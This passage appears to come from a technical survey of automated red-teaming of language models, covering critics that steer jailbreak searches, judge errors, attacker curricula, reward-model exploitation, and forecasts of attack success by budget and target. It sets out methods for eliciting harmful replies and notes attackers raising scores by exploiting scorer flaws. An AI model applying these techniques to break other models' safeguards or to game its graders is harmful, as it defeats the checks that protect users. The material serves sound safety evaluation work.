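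*A Coin Flip for Safety* can also serve as a test of this remedy, because StrongREJECT selected the replies and four other judges then graded them. Those judges were barely able to separate the replies StrongREJECT had flagged correctly from the ones it had flagged by mistake. Biroli's figures are much more encouraging. There, the HarmBench classifier removed nearly all of Granite Guardian's false flags, possibly because those mistakes were easier to spot. A tester can find out whether a second judge catches the first one's mistakes by having people label a few hundred of the flagged replies.

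A final judge corrects the reported result but not the search that produced it. In the example with the dramatic openings, a good final judge would reject every flagged reply, and the tester would correctly report that the search had found nothing. The critic would still have discarded the good opening, and recovering it would require retraining the critic on better labels.

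## When do predictions of attack success fail even with a sound judge?

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a critic trained on its verdicts can send a search in the wrong direction, because the critic's accuracy also depends on which replies it learned from and how the search uses its scores. This usually happens when steering leads to text that was rare in training, when the training data contain almost no failures, or when the search picks the highest of many uncertain estimates. Forecasts for larger budgets and new targets need further assumptions. Some recent forecasts of a model's overall attack success rate have been fairly accurate, but they don't help a search choose between two openings.

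### When steering changes the text

A critic trained on the base model's rollouts gets most of its training data from prefixes that the base model often writes, but steering makes other prefixes common. Suppose one opening occurs once in 10,000 replies, and the critic wrongly gives it a value of 0.9 while correctly giving all the others 0.1. A training set of 10,000 rollouts would include this opening only about once, so training would be unlikely to correct the error. With the exponential steering formula and β = 10, the search picks the opening 23% of the time, even though the critic's average error on the base model's own text is less than 0.0001.

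Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, blame the inaccuracy of existing critics on this gap between training text and steered text. They call their remedy iterative value refinement. A 2025 version of the paper, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, sets out the procedure:

1. The base model writes four completions of each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
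2. The critic learns to predict the final score from every prefix, using the same squared-error loss as CD-FUDGE.
3. The critic steers the base model, the reward model scores the steered completions, and the critic trains on those.

The last step can be repeated, but the main experiments used only two rounds of training. The table shows the average reward when each critic guided a blockwise beam search. VAS is an earlier method whose training labels blend the final score with the critic's own later estimates.

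| Critic | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Full-response reward model (ARGS) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Rollout labels (FUDGE) | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Blended labels (VAS) | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Four completions per prompt, no refinement | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four completions per prompt, with refinement | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Refinement raised the reward by 0.3 on dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries, where most of the improvement over FUDGE came from the extra completions. A third round on dialogue raised the reward only slightly, to 3.15. Refinement also gives the critic more data, which might explain part of the gain, but a fifth completion per prompt from the unsteered model added little, so the steered text probably mattered too.

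Stronger evidence comes from varying how hard the critic steers. On summaries, the three older methods began to lose reward once the KL divergence from the base model passed 0.4. At 0.8, the refined critic reached a reward of about 3.5, while the others stayed below 3.2. The same reward model labelled the training text and graded the results, so a change of judge can't explain the decline.

Refinement also changes what the critic predicts. Suppose an opening leads to failure 10% of the time when the target finishes alone and 50% of the time when the critic steers the rest. A refined critic learns to predict 50%. To predict what the unmodified target would do, a tester should steer only far enough to reach the unusual prefixes, let the target finish alone, and train the critic on those outcomes.

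### Too few failures to learn from

A well-defended target may refuse almost every attempt. Suppose an attacker trains with GRPO in groups of 64 attempts and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Only about one group in 157 then contains a success. In every other group, all the scores are zero, so no message gets any credit.

When the training data contains no successful attacks, scoring individual tokens doesn't help, because there is no success to attribute to any of them. A critic trained on this data achieves a very low error by predicting zero everywhere. A whole-response reward model needs pairs in which one reply shows more of the target behaviour than the other, but two refusals differ mainly in style.

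An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much the supply of failures in a critic's training data matters. They trained one critic on replies from a safety-trained Llama 3 8B and another on replies from a version without its safeguards, then used each critic to steer both models towards safe replies.

| Model being steered | Safe replies, no steering | Critic from the safety-trained model | Critic from the unsafeguarded model |
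|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Unsafeguarded | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The critic trained on the unsafeguarded model's replies did better on both models. The researchers suspect this is because those replies were more varied. The replies also included far more failures, since the unsafeguarded model failed about five times as often as the safety-trained one. The test used 200 prompts, so the critic's advantage was fewer than three prompts on the safety-trained model and about ten on the unsafeguarded one.

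*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving an attacker something to learn from, both using a modified copy of the target that readily shows the behaviour. The first, an existing method called the propensity bound, replaces the usual reward. It samples replies from the copy and adjusts for how likely the original target would be to write them. In the poem audit, the original might be 50 times less likely than the copy to write a particular gushing reply after one message, and 500 times less likely after another. If the replies are equally flattering, the first message earns the higher reward, even if the original has never gushed after either.

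The second method is a curriculum in which the attacker trains first against the modified copy and then against versions increasingly close to the original. It moves to the next version whenever its average score is high enough. The final stage uses the unmodified target, and success rates from earlier stages are not estimates of the success rate against that target.

Neither the curriculum nor the propensity bound did better in every test. The researchers first trained a separate attacker for each of several behaviours that thousands of earlier attempts had failed to elicit. The curriculum had the higher average success rate in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target, though its rates ranged from below 1% to 61% and some training runs never succeeded. With the propensity bound, the success rate stayed at or near zero in 11 of the 12, partly because the attacker often kept refusing to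 write prompts at all, which a better reward may not fix.

The order reversed when one attacker trained on eight behaviours together and then tried 39 new ones.

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B, new behaviours | gpt-oss-120b, new behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Original target only | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Direct training did about as well as the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b, probably because a mixture of easy and hard behaviours forms a natural curriculum, with the easy ones supplying the first successes. Burzyński and colleagues give the same explanation. A tester with too few successes may therefore benefit from adding easier tasks before building a new scoring method.

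### One reply is a poor label

Even when failures are common enough, a single reply is an unreliable measure of how well a prompt works. Suppose one prompt succeeds 20% of the time and another 50%. If the tester draws one reply to each, the better prompt scores higher 40% of the time, the worse one scores higher 10% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. With ten replies to each, the better prompt has the higher average 89% of the time.

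Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, drew ten replies to each of 10,329 prompts from each of 20 open models, over two million in all. They summarised each set of ten by its mean judge score, which estimates expected attack success, and its maximum, which is the score of the worst reply.

In the example, the chance of at least one success in ten replies is 89% for the weaker prompt and 99.9% for the stronger one, so the maximum would usually show no difference between them, even though the stronger prompt works two and a half times as often. The maximum is the right summary for a tester who wants to know whether the target can fail at all, but the mean is a better label for a critic that has to predict how the next reply will turn out.

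A critic can learn from one reply per prompt, because its errors average out over many similar prefixes. With a fixed budget, it may be better to draw one reply to each of 1,000 prompts than ten replies to each of 100, since the wider set covers more kinds of text. The tester needs several replies per prompt to rank particular prompts, as in a search that keeps an archive of the best ones, because a prompt that enters the archive on one lucky reply may stay there for a long time.

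Noisy outcomes also make critics look worse than they are. Suppose half the prompts in a test succeed 20% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time, and a critic predicts these probabilities exactly. The tester draws one reply to each prompt, then pairs each prompt that succeeded with each one that failed and checks how often the critic gave the successful prompt a higher value. Counting ties as half, this perfect critic scores only 66%. An accuracy of 60% or 65% against single outcomes may therefore be close to the best possible, and a tester can't tell whether it is without drawing several replies to each prompt.

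### Errors among the top candidates

A search selects the prefixes with the highest predicted values, which are more likely to be overestimates. Suppose the true values of 1,000 prefixes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a critic's errors are independent of them and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest score will be about 0.53, but the prefix that gets it will have a true value of only 0.41 on average. Even if the critic's errors average zero over the whole set, its error on the chosen prefix is more than twice its typical error.

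The highest-scoring prefix usually ranks first partly because it works well and partly because luck raised its score, so that score tends to overestimate the attack's success. The tester can correct the estimate by drawing fresh replies from the chosen prefix and averaging the judge's scores. Replies used to choose the prefix don't count as fresh, because the same luck affects their scores.

Larger searches also find rarer critic errors. If a critic badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, a search over 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one, while a search over 100,000 will almost certainly include one. Token-level search is more likely than best-of-N to encounter these errors because it compares far more scores, although neighbouring prefixes probably share many of their errors.

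Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately looked for such mistakes. They trained a language model to write replies that one reward model rated above average and a second rated very low. The attack succeeded if the first reward model preferred the new reply to an alternative that people thought better. For comparison, they used a model trained on the reward for three times the length of training that gave the best results. The table gives success rates from 50 human-rated pairs per method, with standard errors of up to about six points.

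| Reward model | Excessive ordinary training | Deliberate search for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 79% |

Three reward models that were among the best performers on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, still gave high scores to some plainly bad replies. One rewarded replies that merely repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated text without punctuation.

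Adding about 1,000 of these replies to the training data as rejected examples, over two rounds, made the reward model much harder to exploit. Ordinary training against the new reward model kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps. Yet the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a good average benchmark score is very weak evidence of how a scorer will behave under search. The new process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the standard one, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

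Disagreement between two scorers can serve as a warning that takes less work to obtain, but only for extreme candidates. In a simulation where a third model defined the true quality of a reply, Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had a correlation with quality of −0.05 on ordinary replies and −0.70 on replies from the deliberate search. A tester could therefore use disagreement to decide which top-ranked candidates to check, but shouldn't subtract it from every score. Disagreement also fails to flag any reply that both scorers overrate.

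These tests covered only whole-response models, so it is less clear how easily a search can exploit a token-level critic. The same problem occurs in red teaming, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that a trained attacker raised its automated score without providing meaningful evidence about the defence.

### Forecasting a larger budget

Testers often run a few attempts and want to predict the attack success rate after many more. The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict it. Suppose every request in one test set has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. In a second set, 2% of requests have a 50% chance and the rest have none. Both sets average 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, 63% of requests in the first set and 2% in the second have succeeded at least once.

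*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect. On three targets, single attempts succeeded 4.69%, 1.77% and 0.22% of the time. If these rates had applied equally to every request, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded on about 99%, 83% and 20% of requests, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%.

A forecast therefore needs the distribution of success chances across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N it gives

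ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. With α = 0.3, multiplying the budget by ten halves the share of requests that remain unbroken.

The forecast can also fail when the attacker spreads attempts over many requests, because the formula assumes that all N go to the same one. If each attempt uses a new random request, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average rate. In the second test set, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success when spread over random requests, but only a 2% chance when they all go to a single random request.

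The Beta assumption can fail when the success chances form two groups. A Beta curve can have one peak in the middle or rise at both ends, but it can't have one peak near zero and another partway up. If the success chances in a test set are distributed that way, the fitted curve will have the wrong shape however many attempts the tester makes.

For budgets up to the number of attempts already made on each request, a tester can predict attack success without assuming how success rates are distributed across requests. If a request succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts, a random ten of those attempts have a 27% chance of including a success. The tester can average these chances over all requests and check any fitted curve against the result.

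A forecast for more attempts than have been made depends mainly on the requests that haven't succeeded yet. After 100 failed attempts, a request's true chance of success per attempt could be zero or as high as 3%. Over 10,000 attempts, a request with a 3% chance would almost certainly succeed, while one with no chance never would. The data can't settle which is right for a single request, so the forecast relies mostly on the assumed distribution of these chances across requests. Such forecasts can still be accurate, as Biroli's law was when extended from 100 attempts to 10,000.

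### Forecasting a new target

Predicting an attack's success rate on a new target requires results from earlier targets, and those results must all measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't meet this condition. Two rates are a poor basis for a trend if they come from different requests, numbers of attempts or definitions of success.

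Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, avoided much of this by running the same four attacks, with up to 25 attempts per request, on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They predicted success from the capability gap, which is the difference between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Both the scores and the success rate first go through the logit transformation, log(p / (1 − p)), which turns a share p into a number without upper or lower limits:

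logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

These constants describe the median trend across targets. The formula gives a success rate of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. The researchers also apply it to human testers, whom they assume to score 89.8%, and predict a success rate of 11% against a future target that scores 95%. That forecast relies on a curve fitted to model attackers rather than people, and it assumes that people will keep using similar methods.

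Predictions based on general capability evidently can't account for unusually strong safeguards. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability suggested, probably because of their safety training. The fit for the most vulnerable case of each target explains 83% of the variance, but only with those four excluded. Predictions may also fail for attackers with special training, which could make a model a better attacker without raising its MMLU-Pro score.

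Panfilov and colleagues tested the curve for one model family on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, and report a close match. The targets were new, but the test was fairly easy. Every target was more capable than every attacker, so the test covered only one end of the curve. When the predicted and actual success rates are both low, the absolute error is small even if the prediction is off by a factor of two.

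Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used similarity between models instead. They sent the same prompts to many models, converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the models' average replies were. They then predicted a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of models that answer similarly. Harmless prompts worked about as well for this as many harmful ones, so part of the test can be done without an attack.

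The researchers split 79 models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. Their best method combined similarity, the new model's own results, and an estimate adapted from educational testing that accounts for each prompt's difficulty. With only five prompts per new model, its predicted success rate was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the educational-testing estimate alone. Counting successes on five prompts would be off by about 17 points for a model with a true rate of 30%.

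Similarity matters most when the tester can run very few prompts. In a simpler combination of similarity and direct counts, the counts got 17% of the weight with one prompt and 84% with 50 prompts. With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full test set, this combination scored 0.94 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

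These errors probably understate how hard it is to predict attack success on a new kind of model. The 82 models in the full collection came from 24 providers, so a random split usually leaves close relatives of a test model in the training set. The main results also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with those from a language-model judge, which is high but still allows sizeable differences on individual models.

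### Average rates and individual prefixes

An accurate forecast of the average attack success rate can be useless to a search. Suppose a target fails on 10% of its replies, and a critic gives every prefix a value of 0.1. The critic is exactly right about the average but doesn't help the search choose between prefixes. A critic that doubled every true value would overestimate the failure rate but still rank every prefix correctly. Value Probes trained on a weaker model's audits could remain useful on a stronger model in the same way, by ranking prefixes correctly even when their estimates are wrong.

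Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge that guided its search. When one success among 25 attempts was enough, the success rate hardly depended on the judge. When only the attempt that the judge ranked highest counted, stronger judges led to higher success rates. A success rate over many attempts can therefore hide large differences in ranking ability, because a successful attempt counts even if the judge ranked it low.

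Angell, Brinkmann and He predicted the outcome of individual prompts, which is closer to what a search requires. They used a prompt's mean score on one model to predict whether at least one of ten replies from another model would score 0.5 or more. Across 380 ordered pairs of models, the predictions tended to be better when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly, and they were never poor for highly similar pairs. Predictions were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity doesn't rule out transfer.

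Even this doesn't show that a critic can rank prefixes on a new target. The prompts combined 33 strategies with 313 requests, so a predictor could do well by recognising that some strategies work on most models and some requests are easy. A beam search chooses between continuations of the same request, often with the same strategy, so recognising those patterns often wouldn't help it choose.

A tester can check directly whether the critic's ranking holds on the new target. For a single request, they could take 20 prefixes from near the top of the ranking and 20 from the middle, and let the target finish each one ten times. If the target fails in 20% of replies for the top group and 10% for the middle group, the gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, provided that prefixes within each group have similar failure rates. This takes 400 replies. When failures are much rarer, the check needs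 far more replies, because otherwise both groups will contain almost no failures.
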